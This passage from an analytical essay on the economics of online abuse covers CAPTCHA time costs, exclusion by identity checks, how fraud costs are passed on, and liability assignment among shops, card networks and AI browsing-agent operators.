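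The cost to users is the hardest to measure. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, in *Dazed and Confused* (2023), estimated that people had spent 819 million hours over 13 years on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the box to tick. They valued that time at $6.1 billion or more in wages, about $7.45 an hour.

The tick-box version was less than ten years old at the time, so the 13 years must include some other kind of puzzle. Spread over four billion internet users, 63 million hours a year is also only about a minute each. The total includes the time CAPTCHAs take but not the time they save by keeping out spam that someone would otherwise have to delete.

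Stop Junk Mail's objection to pricing idle seconds also applies here, but a CAPTCHA still costs the user more than the attacker. Even if people value their time at only a tenth of $7.45 an hour, a 20-second puzzle costs them about 0.4 cents, twice a typical solving fee.

Phone and identity checks take little time for most people but shut some out completely. A site deciding whether to add a check has no reason to count what those people lose. Suppose a check stops $8,000 of abuse a year but excludes 1% of 100,000 honest applicants. If the site would have earned $5 from each of these 1,000 people, it gives up $5,000 but still comes out $3,000 ahead, so it will adopt the check. If each person would have gained $10 from using the service, they lose $10,000 between them, and the check does more harm than good overall.

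Some customers aren't refused but choose not to buy online. In a 2010 survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, 14% of British consumers said that security worries had kept them from buying online. Most of these people bought the same goods in shops, so Anderson and colleagues counted mainly the lost benefit of easier searching. They estimated this loss at $700 million a year, more than three times the amount lost to online card fraud in Britain.

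Honest customers also lose out when abuse leads a shop to withdraw a coupon or a software company to end its free trial. Surveys are unlikely to record this loss, since people who never saw an offer don't know they missed it.

### Who can pass the cost on

A company can recover the cost of abuse from its customers if its competitors face the same cost. If fraud costs every online shop 0.3% of its sales, prices will tend to rise by about that much, and shoppers will pay most of it. But a shop that alone loses $20,600 to an attack can't raise its prices without losing customers to its competitors. Card testing hits particular shops at particular times, so its victims usually have to absorb the loss.

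Large platforms have an advantage over small ones even when nobody raises a price. If good screening costs $50,000 a year, a platform with 50 million users pays a tenth of a cent per user, while a forum with 5,000 users pays $10. Reiley and Rao found that economies of scale in stopping spam had helped to concentrate email in a few providers, and Anderson and colleagues expected Google and Microsoft to be the long-term winners. Abuse can therefore benefit the largest companies by driving users away from smaller rivals that protect them less well.

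Card networks are in an even stronger position because they write the rules. Visa says it invested more than $10 billion over five years in preventing fraud and improving its systems. It can recover that from the fees on all its payments, and it also charges an acquirer a penalty when fraud there exceeds the limit. The acquirer passes the penalty to the merchant, who often can't pass it on to anyone else.

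Volunteer-run sites don't charge users, so they can't cover the cost of abuse by raising prices. When scrapers increase their hosting costs or fake accounts fill their pages, the volunteers can ask for donations, spend more of their own time on the site, or close the open sign-up that attracted contributors, which leaves readers with less to read.

### Liability and the cheapest way to prevent harm

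A standard principle in the economics of law, developed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to make whoever could prevent a harm most cheaply pay for it, so that they have a reason to prevent it. Similarly, Moore and Anderson (2011) argue that security often fails because the organisations defending systems do not bear the full cost of failure.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that card testing costs each of 1,000 shops $100 a year. Each shop could protect itself for $150, or the card network could stop 90% of the attacks on all of them for $20,000.

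| Who is liable | What they do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop | Accepts the loss, because protection costs more | $100,000 |
| The network | Spends $20,000 and pays for the remaining $10,000 of losses | $30,000 |

In theory, the shops could instead pay the network to act, since $20 from each would cover the work. But the network's blocking protects every shop, including those that refuse to pay, so each shop has a reason to let the others pay.

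If the network paid for everything, a shop would have nothing at stake and might not bother to fix a badly protected checkout, which only the shop can fix. The best arrangement therefore splits the cost according to what each party can see and change. VAMP does some of this by holding acquirers responsible for the merchants they accept, but it charges Visa nothing when Visa's own detection fails. Visa has other reasons to reduce fraud, including the risk that people will stop trusting its cards.

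Liability often goes to whoever has the least power to refuse it. Anderson and colleagues suspected that British banks' reported fraud losses fell after 2008 partly because banks pushed losses onto merchants and cardholders. They added that this may hurt the banks themselves, because customers who trust that they will get their money back may do more of their banking online, which costs the bank less than running branches.

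The companies that operate browsing agents could also prevent some abuse cheaply. They can see when one customer asks an agent to open fifty accounts on fifty sites, while each site receives only one sign-up. However, a company liable for every misuse would probably also refuse many harmless requests, such as a search for coupons. Liability would also push some abusers towards open models that they can run on their own computers, without a company overseeing their use.

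Arresting abusers protects every possible victim, so no single company will pay for it. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent about $400 million a year on policing cybercrime and $3.4 billion on antivirus software alone. Both their studies recommended spending less on protection and more on catching criminals, partly because of evidence that a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents. If cheap agents bring in thousands of people who each take a few dollars, prosecuting them individually will cost far more than they stole. The recommendation makes more sense for the few sellers who supply those people with phone numbers, stolen cards and internet connections.
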